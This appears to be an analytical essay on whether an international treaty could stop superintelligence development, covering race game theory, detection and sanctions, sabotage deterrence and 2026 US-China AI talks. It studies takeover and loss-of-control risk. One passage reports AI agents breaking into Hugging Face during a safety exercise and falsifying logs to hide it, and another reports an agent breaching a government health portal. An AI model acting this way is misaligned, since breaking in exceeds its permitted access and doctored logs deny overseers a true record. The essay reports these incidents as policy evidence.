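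A treaty meant to last for decades would need $g$ to stay around 1.2 to 1.4 the whole time, and there is no good evidence that limiting compute would achieve that by itself. Governments would have to restrict research as well, which means monitoring at least several thousand people and probably tens of thousands. That is far fewer than everyone who works with AI, so the task is smaller than critics sometimes suggest. But the research that matters most for a long treaty is the kind a few people can do with a few chips. Nobody knows how to monitor that research, which was the reason for targeting the largest labs.

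## Would actors who believe they can succeed obey the treaty?

A few researchers with a few chips might escape the inspectors, and a government might hide a much larger project. A state or lab that thinks it can build and control superintelligence may expect to gain so much that sanctions would hardly deter it. Nobody knows the true odds, so each actor has to rely on its own estimate, and a leader who wrongly believes the system will obey has as much reason to break the treaty as one who is right.

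### When is restraint the better choice?

Suppose two rival states each choose between building superintelligence and holding back. A state that builds it controls it with probability $p$. Success is worth 100 to the winner. A disaster costs both states 100, and a state loses just as much if its rival succeeds. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. One state's expected results are then:

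| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **$p = 0.9$:** hold back | 0 | −100 |
| **$p = 0.9$:** build | 80 | −10 |
| **$p = 0.4$:** hold back | 0 | −100 |
| **$p = 0.4$:** build | −20 | −60 |

At $p = 0.9$, each state does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get −10, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty without penalties would collapse.

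At $p = 0.4$, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A treaty can hold in this situation without penalties, as long as each state trusts the other to comply.

Only the belief about control has changed between the two games. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, works out where one game turns into the other. If $V$ is the value of success and $D$ the cost of disaster, the game becomes a stag hunt when the perceived risk of disaster satisfies

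$$1 - p > \frac{V}{V + D}$$

If disaster is as bad as success is good, the risk of disaster has to exceed 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad, the risk has to exceed only 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, only 1%. This threshold doesn't depend on the harm from losing to a rival, so fear of losing cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

That fear does affect how much trust a state needs. In the example with $p = 0.4$, a state should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to comply. Near the point where the game changes, it needs to be almost certain that the other will comply. But if it thinks $p$ is 0.9 and disaster is 99 times as bad as success is good, a 9% chance of compliance is enough.

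*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt (or "trust dilemma"). It adopts the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and mainly want to survive. On those assumptions, a rival that expected to lose might attack before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its owner's survival if the owner lost control of it. And the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their own country's constitution.

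In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. A state would then hold back if it thought the other had more than a one-in-nine chance of complying. They conclude that the treaty could work with far from perfect verification and would probably need little enforcement.

That conclusion depends a lot on the payoffs, and another example in the same paper leads to a different one. In this example, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, but also a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence no better than extinction, so it accepts a 10% risk of losing control to avoid the 20% risk that China builds it. A treaty could change that decision by convincing the United States that the chance of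 China building superintelligence was below 10%. This would work on a state that only wanted security, but not necessarily on one that wanted dominance for its own sake. A leader who expected to control the system personally might also see the danger to the constitution as an advantage.

### How likely does detection have to be?

The same reasoning shows how much checking a treaty needs. Suppose an actor is considering a secret project while everyone else complies. Others catch it before it finishes with probability $d$, stop the project and impose a penalty $S$. If complying is worth 0, the actor cheats when

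$$(1-d)\,[\,pV - (1-p)D\,] > dS$$

The left side is what the actor expects to gain from finishing the project, and the right side is the expected penalty. The table gives the chance of detection needed to deter the actor, with $V = 100$ throughout. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured any of these quantities.

| Actor's belief that it will keep control | $D = 100$, $S = 20$ | $D = 100$, $S = 200$ | $D = 500$, $S = 20$ |
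|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 82% | 31% | 78% |
| 90% | 80% | 29% | 67% |
| 60% | 50% | 9% | None needed |
| 50% | None needed | None needed | None needed |

Deterring an actor that is 90% confident of success takes much closer monitoring than deterring one that is 60% confident. In an earlier example, a rival with a 5% chance each month of finding a secret project had a 46% chance of finding it within a year. By the first column, that is slightly too low to deter even the 60% confident actor from a one-year project. Larger penalties would help a lot, but only if they take effect before the project succeeds.

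The formula also assumes that detection stops the project. If others catch the actor but can't stop it, an actor that is 90% sure of success still expects to gain 80 and lose at most 20, so no amount of detection deters it. North Korea built nuclear weapons even though inspectors caught its false declaration early.

The most serious omission is the fear that somebody else is cheating. Suppose the actor thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's secret project will succeed or cause a disaster, either of which would be worth −100 to it. Complying is then worth −20 instead of 0. If finishing first removes that threat and getting caught leaves it in place, the 50% believer, who previously would have complied without monitoring, now cheats unless the chance of detection is at least 50%. For the 60% believer, the threshold is 67%. Better verification therefore makes cheating riskier and also gives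 honest parties less reason to fear that others are cheating.

The illustration leaves out other things too. The actor might try again after a failed attempt. It might hurry to avoid detection and take fewer precautions, which would lower $p$. And a government does not have a single estimate of $p$, because its generals, scientists and politicians may disagree.

### What happens in a race without a treaty

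*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team keeps building AI and chooses only how careful to be. Each team has a fixed level of capability, and its score is that capability minus its precautions. The highest score wins. The more precautions the winner took, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

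In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1, and capability varies by twice as much as a team can gain by dropping all precautions. The risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. With five teams instead of two, the risk when no team has any information rises from zero to 60%. More teams make the race more dangerous in most versions of the model, which is a reason to keep the number of frontier projects small even without a ban.

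Information about rivals' progress increases the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This is a problem for a treaty with inspections, which would show each side roughly how far the other had got.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead almost decides the race. In their model, luck also affects who wins, so the stronger side sometimes loses. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close, and which effect is larger depends on how much a small lead is worth.

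The paper illustrates this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile factories, hoping the United States would give up the race. The United States couldn't check the claim, so it built faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that race. But the launch of Sputnik publicly showed how close the two countries were in space technology, and this made the United States hurry. In a race to superintelligence, small leads would matter enormously if the first owner gained complete dominance. By this model, people who expect that outcome should worry about what inspections will have revealed if the treaty later collapses.

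Neither model includes an option to stop building, even for a team that takes every precaution. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), similarly assumes that one of two countries is certain to develop human-level AI and that each chooses only whether to accelerate. It finds that countries are more likely to accelerate when the perceived advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk looks larger, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still race. Despite its title, the study agrees with the LessWrong essay that beliefs about danger decide whether restraint can last. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accounting for cumulative risks to human survival could create conditions for cooperation.

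*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that can pause. It assumes that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. Its formulas give two thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where luck matters little. If a disaster would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, each state will pause if the other does. If that ratio reaches about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races.

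The results change when one state is ahead. Suppose its lead would give it an 88% chance of winning if both states behaved alike, and a disaster would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. The leader then does best to pause whatever the other state does. The trailing state does best to race, because the leader's pause gives it a better chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion, and it formalizes the fear that a treaty would stop only careful developers.

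The paper's model makes pausing look fairly attractive because when both states pause, one of them still wins safely in the end. "Pause" therefore means something closer to careful development than to a lasting ban. In the simpler game at the start of this section, a 15% risk would justify restraint only if disaster were nearly six times as bad as success is good. In the paper's model, both states also agree on how bad disaster would be, though disagreement about that may be what breaks the treaty. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

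### Changing what leaders believe

Supporters of a ban mostly argue that nobody who understood the danger would be confident enough of success to cheat. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a reckless state might build superintelligence if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But the page argues that those odds are badly wrong and that building superintelligence today would be suicide. On this view, leaders who agreed would keep to a treaty for the same reason that North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons.

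This is a good argument about what would happen if leaders agreed, but it doesn't explain how to persuade them. Shared evidence might help, such as experiments in which the American and Chinese governments both watch a system evade its controls. The evidence also has to be common knowledge, as Abraham and colleagues point out, because it isn't enough for both governments to be frightened if each suspects that the other is not.

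Success in safety research could make the problem worse, because as researchers learn how to control advanced AI, $p$ rises, and so does the temptation to leave the treaty. In the first column of the detection table, raising $p$ from 50% to 90% raises the required chance of detection from zero to 80%. A disaster would be less likely if someone did cheat, but one government would be more likely to end up in charge of everyone. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance on what should happen when control starts to look possible.

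The most optimistic actor's belief also matters more than the average belief. If ten actors could build superintelligence, and each has an independent 5% chance of being confident enough to cheat, the chance that at least one tries is about 40%. With three actors, it is about 14%. This is an argument for controlling chips, which would leave fewer actors able to act on a mistaken belief.

### Benefits for members and sanctions for cheats

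Benefits may be enough to persuade countries with little prospect of building superintelligence to obey the treaty. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving members access to supervised computing clusters for useful applications, and having rich members help poorer ones pay for monitoring. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a similar bargain between two rivals, in which the one behind gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. This bargain needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of leading are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

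Benefits do less to deter secret cheating, because a member keeps receiving them until it is caught. In the illustration, losing benefits worth 20 would add that amount to the penalty. The chance of detection needed to deter the 60% believer would then fall from 50% to 33%, but only from 80% to 67% for the 90% believer. The United States and China would also supply most of the benefits, so they would lose little by being cut off.

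Sanctions have similar limits. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. Threats of trade restrictions and visa bans could therefore work if the two acted together. If one of them cheated, the other would have to impose most of the sanctions and would suffer much of the economic damage itself. Sanctions also usually take years to hurt a government, whereas a hidden cluster might finish its training run in three months.

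### Companies have different reasons to cheat

Most of the models treat a country as one player, but companies build the AI. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have each put the risk of AI taking over at 10% or more, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero". If these executives think disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk should make them prefer a mutual halt.

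AI labs that warn about the dangers of advanced AI keep building it. This may be because they don't believe their own warnings, as some people claim, or because they are in a stag hunt, where each lab would prefer that everyone stop but will continue if it expects its rivals to. Their current behaviour therefore can't show whether they would still build if their rivals stopped. Their behaviour under an enforced halt would be better evidence, but nobody has observed that yet.

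Decision-makers' personal stakes may also differ from their country's. A commenter on the essay points out that for an individual, getting superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. That raises $V$ for whoever makes the decision, including heads of government.

Companies are much easier to deter than states. A government can search a company's offices, freeze its accounts and imprison its executives, and its staff can report violations to the police. A lab in a country that enforces the treaty therefore faces a high chance of detection and a penalty it cannot easily survive. It could still move abroad or lobby its government to leave the treaty. To prevent labs from escaping the rules by moving, MIRI's draft treaty applies its research ban to citizens and companies of member states wherever they are.

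The greater danger is a lab that cheats with its government's support. The police would then protect the project instead of investigating it, and the lab's own incentives would no longer matter much.

### Countries that refuse to join

A treaty can work without every country's signature if its members control the supply of AI chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition including the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands could deny outsiders new AI chips and the machines that make them. Members would also stop outsiders from renting members' chips remotely and ban imports of AI services from non-members. The outsiders' existing chips would gradually break or become obsolete. A state that left the treaty would have to spend 12 months helping to dismantle its chip clusters, so that it couldn't join, build up its capacity and then leave with it.

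Outsiders could still undermine the treaty without starting a project of their own. They might attract researchers from member countries, host work for a government that wanted to cheat, or develop better algorithms. Monitoring them would also cost money, and each member's share would be largest at the beginning, when the coalition had the fewest members.

MIRI's team thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage in chips. That may be too optimistic for capabilities that somebody has already reached. A thousand H100s running for a year provide about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly a fortieth of Epoch's estimate for training Grok 4. If training methods become three times more efficient each year, those chips could match Grok 4's training run in 3.4 years, or in 1.6 years if efficiency improves tenfold annually. Superintelligence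 might need far more compute, in which case MIRI's estimate could be right. Progress outside the coalition should also be slower if the best researchers are inside it and obey its rules.

In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (June 2026), Charles Ferguson, not the historian Niall Ferguson mentioned earlier, dismissed proposals for AI treaties and pauses, arguing that they require universal compliance and that reliable verification is nearly impossible. He points out that people can conceal or falsify software and training data. That is a stronger objection to controlling drones or downloaded models, his main subject, than to controlling very large training runs, which need hardware that few companies can make. He also thinks the United States and China could enforce some degree of global order if they cooperated, which is close to what the coalition assumes.

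Political scientists disagree about whether such a coalition should try to limit development at all. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are too alike and too closely mixed to inspect safely (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania). They would prefer an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable. Companies might join to keep access to lucrative government markets.

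Katzke and Futerman use the same theory to reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. They think projects large enough to build it would stand out from most civilian AI, and that no economy could depend on superintelligence before anyone had built it. They concede that distributed training or much better algorithms could change this. The kind of cartel Vaynman and Volpe want might be easier to create, but it would let the race to superintelligence continue.

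### When members may use force

Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty allows "protective actions" against anyone credibly moving towards superintelligence, including states that never signed. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, these actions would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, members could destroy models, chips and whole development programmes, while trying to limit other damage.

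Force can stop a project before it finishes, which sanctions usually can't. The threat of force might also make using it unnecessary. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website argues that even a leader who doubted the danger would hesitate to defy the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain if all of them regarded a superintelligence project as a threat to their lives. That seems plausible for a small or medium-sized state.

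The website cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. About nine months later, the United States was at war with Iran. The strike may not have caused the war, but the example no longer provides much reassurance that limited force won't escalate.

The threat is least credible against the countries most able to build superintelligence, because they have nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in the RAND collection, argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or safely invade it. If he is right, being first is worth less than many people think, since the winner could not dictate terms to other nuclear powers. That weakens the motive to cheat, but the same weapons would protect a cheating state from attack, which makes the treaty harder to enforce.

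Leaders may not share Fearon's view. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that a state could attack because it feared a rival was about to overcome its nuclear deterrent, even if the rival could not do so. He suggests that states reduce the temptation to attack by making their AI facilities harder to destroy, threatening retaliation, or offering reassurance and rewards. The first two would also make Article XII harder to enforce, because they would protect datacentres used to break the treaty.

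### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. It argues that a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb datacentres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every major power expects sabotage, none has much reason to make the attempt.

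The scheme has an advantage over a later penalty because a successful attack removes the prize. It also doesn't require rivals to trust each other or agree on a text. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the conditions for it largely exist already, since states can threaten each other's datacentres. They would strengthen it by communicating more clearly what would provoke an attack and by building datacentres away from cities.

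Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than AI deterrence. Everybody knows when a nuclear attack has happened, but states would disagree about when an ordinary AI project had become a bid for dominance. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a response by David Abecassis of MIRI, discusses the changes that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. A treaty with a fixed compute threshold could make the trigger clearer, because both sides would know in advance which training runs were forbidden.

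Without inspections, states would also attack on weaker evidence. Suppose 5 of 100 suspicious sites contain forbidden projects, and intelligence analysts flag 90% of those but also 10% of the innocent ones. They would flag about 14 sites, more than nine of them innocent. A treaty would let the accused country admit inspectors before anyone attacked, whereas under MAIM it might conclude that an aggressor was trying to hold back its economy.

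Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war than an open attack, partly because the victim may not know who did it. But a victim that mistakes sabotage for a technical failure won't be deterred from trying again. Sabotage is also useless against a project nobody has found, and destroying a datacentre doesn't remove a model that developers have already copied elsewhere. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore depends on good intelligence nearly as much as a treaty does.

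Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends that the United States concentrate on resilience and on countering its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than on controlling the race, so that it can survive whatever course AI takes. This would help against an aggressive state with powerful but controllable AI, but it would offer much less protection if someone built a superintelligence that nobody could control.

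### Could a leaky treaty be worse than none?

Roussel and colleagues' Subversion case shows that a treaty could stop careful developers but not reckless ones, as Yudkowsky's critics fear, even if every state acted rationally. Whether that would be worse than having no treaty depends on how safe the careful lab is and how often the secret project succeeds.

Suppose that without a treaty, a careful lab has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, and a reckless one has a 20% chance. The careful lab would cause a disaster 30% of the time and the reckless one 70% of the time. The total risk of disaster is

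$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$$

If a leaky treaty stops the careful lab but the reckless project gets through with probability $b$, the risk of disaster becomes $0.7b$. The treaty then reduces the risk if $b is below about 54%, or below 26% if the careful lab would cause a disaster only 5% of the time. People who trust the leading lab should therefore worry more about leaks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster whoever builds superintelligence first, and on that view almost any treaty that sometimes prevents superintelligence from being built is better than none.

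Some critics think a dictator's controlled superintelligence would be as bad as extinction, or worse. If it would be equally bad, the total risk without a treaty in the first example is 44%, so the treaty helps only if the reckless project gets past it less than 44% of the time. If it would be worse, the treaty has to stop the project even more often.

These comparisons cover only the years when the treaty is in force. If the treaty expires and the careful lab has learned nothing in the meantime, much of the original risk returns, though the delay does additional good if safety research has gone well. The comparisons also assume that the reckless project's chance of controlling its system stays the same. Without the leader's papers, models and chips, the project would progress more slowly, but secrecy might leave it with fewer people able to spot its mistakes.

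Some gaps in a treaty matter much more than others. A treaty that binds American companies but cannot check China's compliance would fit the critics' description well. If inspectors work in both the United States and China and the coalition controls new chips, a secret project has to start with old or smuggled hardware and avoid detection throughout. A reckless small state outside the treaty might still try, but it would have far fewer chips than the labs that stopped. Governments could reduce the danger further by making each restriction conditional on proof that the other side had accepted the same one, so that a careful lab would stop only when its strongest rivals did.

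## Would the United States and China agree to such limits?

A careful lab that would stop only if its rivals did needs someone to negotiate that agreement, and nearly all of the largest labs are American or Chinese. The United States and a few friendly governments also control most of the supply of advanced chips, and China is the only other country seriously trying to build its own. Neither the United States nor China would have much reason to stop if the other refused, but if both signed, the treaty would cover most frontier training even before other countries joined.

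The United States and China would negotiate from unequal positions. Epoch AI's median estimates for smuggled chips imply that China has around 9% of the world's compute. American companies own most of the rest. Even so, Chinese labs have stayed within months of the leading labs.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their technology, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. That November President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise committed them to little, since neither country had said it wanted to let machines make that decision, and neither could check what the other did.

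Under Donald Trump, the talks became part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI during the eighth round of trade consultations, in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the discussion. Foreign and defence ministries usually handle arms control. With trade officials in charge, the two sides could in principle exchange a concession on AI for one on chips or tariffs, but a dispute over tariffs could end the AI talks.

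Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The Chinese text uses the term AI, while the White House text uses "Super Intelligence". That is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about the superhuman systems that a treaty would try to prevent. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, without adopting it.

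In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to next compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remained under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

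The most specific result came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the 2024 promise well beyond nuclear weapons. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that the Chinese account of the meeting mentions no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. On 28 November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

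*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reported that the two sides had set the dialogue due in November for the 27th. No result seems to have become public by 4 December, when Beijing was again protesting American export controls. The known results of the November meetings are therefore general statements about human control and Bessent's account of an understanding on military AI.

None of this limits development. Neither government has promised to cap its training runs, let the other count its chips, admit an inspector or even declare its large datacentres, which is the mildest rule in any of the treaty proposals. An incident channel is for accidents that have already happened or are under way, so a country could use it faithfully while training whatever models it liked.

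### Why they might go further

One reason for optimism is that AI has started to cause problems across borders. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both cases and quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks a similar break-in is a likely reason for one government to alert the other.

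Neither government can prevent such incidents by regulating only its own companies, since the next agent to enter a hospital's network in one country might come from the other. That is a good argument for some kind of cooperation, but a weaker one for a cap on training, because the most direct remedy for an agent that escapes from a test is a more secure test. To justify a cap on these grounds, governments would have to conclude that more capable agents will keep escaping whatever the labs do, and neither has said so publicly.

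In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate globally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing. A US president who wanted limits might therefore meet less resistance from these two companies than from most industries facing regulation. But the leading companies have the most to gain from slowing everyone down, and Beijing could easily suspect that the limits were meant to benefit them.

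American voters are also more cautious than their government. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for roughly that position. More importantly, respondents did not have to choose between a treaty with China and an American lead, which is how opponents would frame the issue in the Senate.

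Chinese officials were talking about keeping AI under control before the 2026 incidents. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car, which nobody can drive fast with confidence unless the brakes work. China's AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control as a risk. But Chinese labs have kept building larger models, so these statements are weak evidence of what Beijing would sign.

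*China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data. This is better evidence because the controls would cost Chinese companies money. Bessent complains that dangerous Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks. Both governments thus have some interest in controlling who gets such systems, but controlling whether anyone builds them would be a much bigger step.

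### Why they might not

The American government openly opposes limits. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told leaders at the APEC summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* adds that he promised to prevent such regulation, though he accepted that a small part of the technology was bad and needed careful handling. Bessent considers an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If he is right, a treaty that slowed both countries equally would still leave the United States less safe.

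Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved close to the most that the U.S.-China relationship can support. He says in VOA's report that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side can therefore hope to gain by continuing AI development.

The United States can also slow Chinese AI development without slowing its own labs. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. According to A News, the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. Under a treaty, the United States would replace restrictions on China alone with limits on both countries. A president would want that only if he considered AI itself at least as great a threat as China.

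Export controls may become less useful as China develops its own chips. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it is trying to develop its own, and he thinks it is probably many years behind. If so, Washington has little reason to hurry. But if China catches up sooner, Washington will lose two things that would help with a treaty: sales records that show roughly how many chips China has, and the option of offering Beijing better chips in return for signing.

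Chinese officials who see American export controls as an attempt to keep China behind may see a cap on training the same way. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state-run newspaper, complains that the United States promotes cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. On 4 December a foreign ministry spokesman accused unnamed countries of building a "technological iron curtain". Chinese officials have reasoned similarly about nuclear weapons, and have long refused to join the United States and Russia in limiting arsenals because those two countries have far larger ones than China.

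Whether a treaty would really preserve the American lead depends on what it limits. A cap on the size of training runs would require much bigger sacrifices from whoever trains the biggest models. Using Epoch's rough estimates for xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the sacrifices would look like this:

| Ceiling | A lab that trains runs like Grok 4's | A lab that trains runs like Kimi K2.5's |
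|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | Must make them 5 times smaller | Could make them 17 times larger |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | Must make them 50 times smaller | Could make them 1.7 times larger |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | Must make them 500 times smaller | Must make them about 6 times smaller |

A cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP per training run would be a rather good deal for China, and American opponents would say it helped Chinese labs catch up. The labs' newest runs may be larger than these, but the pattern should hold as long as American labs train the biggest models. A freeze on the number of chips would instead hold China at around 9% of the world's compute for as long as the treaty lasted, so Beijing would have much more reason to be suspicious. Negotiators who wanted China to sign would have to cap the size of training runs and let the number of supervised chips in China grow.

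American opponents also doubt China's good faith, and the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argued in July 2026 that China would cheat. The worry is serious, because the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a major power can break a treaty on a huge scale. But it is a much stronger objection to a treaty without inspections than to one with them, and the United States could decline to sign if China rejected inspections. Chinese officials have reason to suspect the United States too, since it has many more chips and could hide a larger number without anyone noticing a shortage.

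Talks may also end for reasons unrelated to AI. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over US arms sales to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and China has threatened to retaliate for the new chip rules.

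Personal warmth between the two presidents has kept relations calm so far, but Trump has only about two years left in office. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The president could make a less formal agreement alone, but his successor could abandon it just as easily, and China would know that when deciding how much to give up.

### Steps between a hotline and a cap

People who want limits but don't expect a treaty soon suggest starting with smaller agreements. They usually propose that the two countries first notify each other of incidents, then give advance notice of large training runs, then test verification together, and finally agree to caps.

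The incident channel is the only one of these that the two governments have agreed to, and much of it still has to be set up. Triolo says each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share, and employ technical staff to handle them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and says that anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an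 alert.

The two governments will find it difficult to warn each other quickly. California's frontier safety law normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, which is far too long for a hotline. Developers may also take days to learn that their own systems were responsible. OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and that it realised only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Until then, the American government could not have warned anyone about OpenAI's agents, even with a good hotline to Beijing.

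A government must also be willing to use the channel. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Sending an AI alert would be even more awkward, because the sender would be admitting that one of its labs had lost control of something and revealing a little about how it happened. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect that information.

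Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, suggests the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is probably the easiest addition, since Bessent already wants to compare testing methods and each government could enforce the same tests on its own companies without admitting foreigners. However, release rules don't cover a model that a lab keeps for its own use. Such a model could speed up the lab's research for months, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

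Advance notice of large training runs would be the first step to address AI development itself. To give it, each government would need to know about the runs in its own country. In the United States, an order that Biden signed in 2023 made companies report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. China makes developers register many AI services before offering them to the public, but that is too late for advance notice of training. A notice could include only the start date, the number of chips and an estimate of the total FLOP, without any code.

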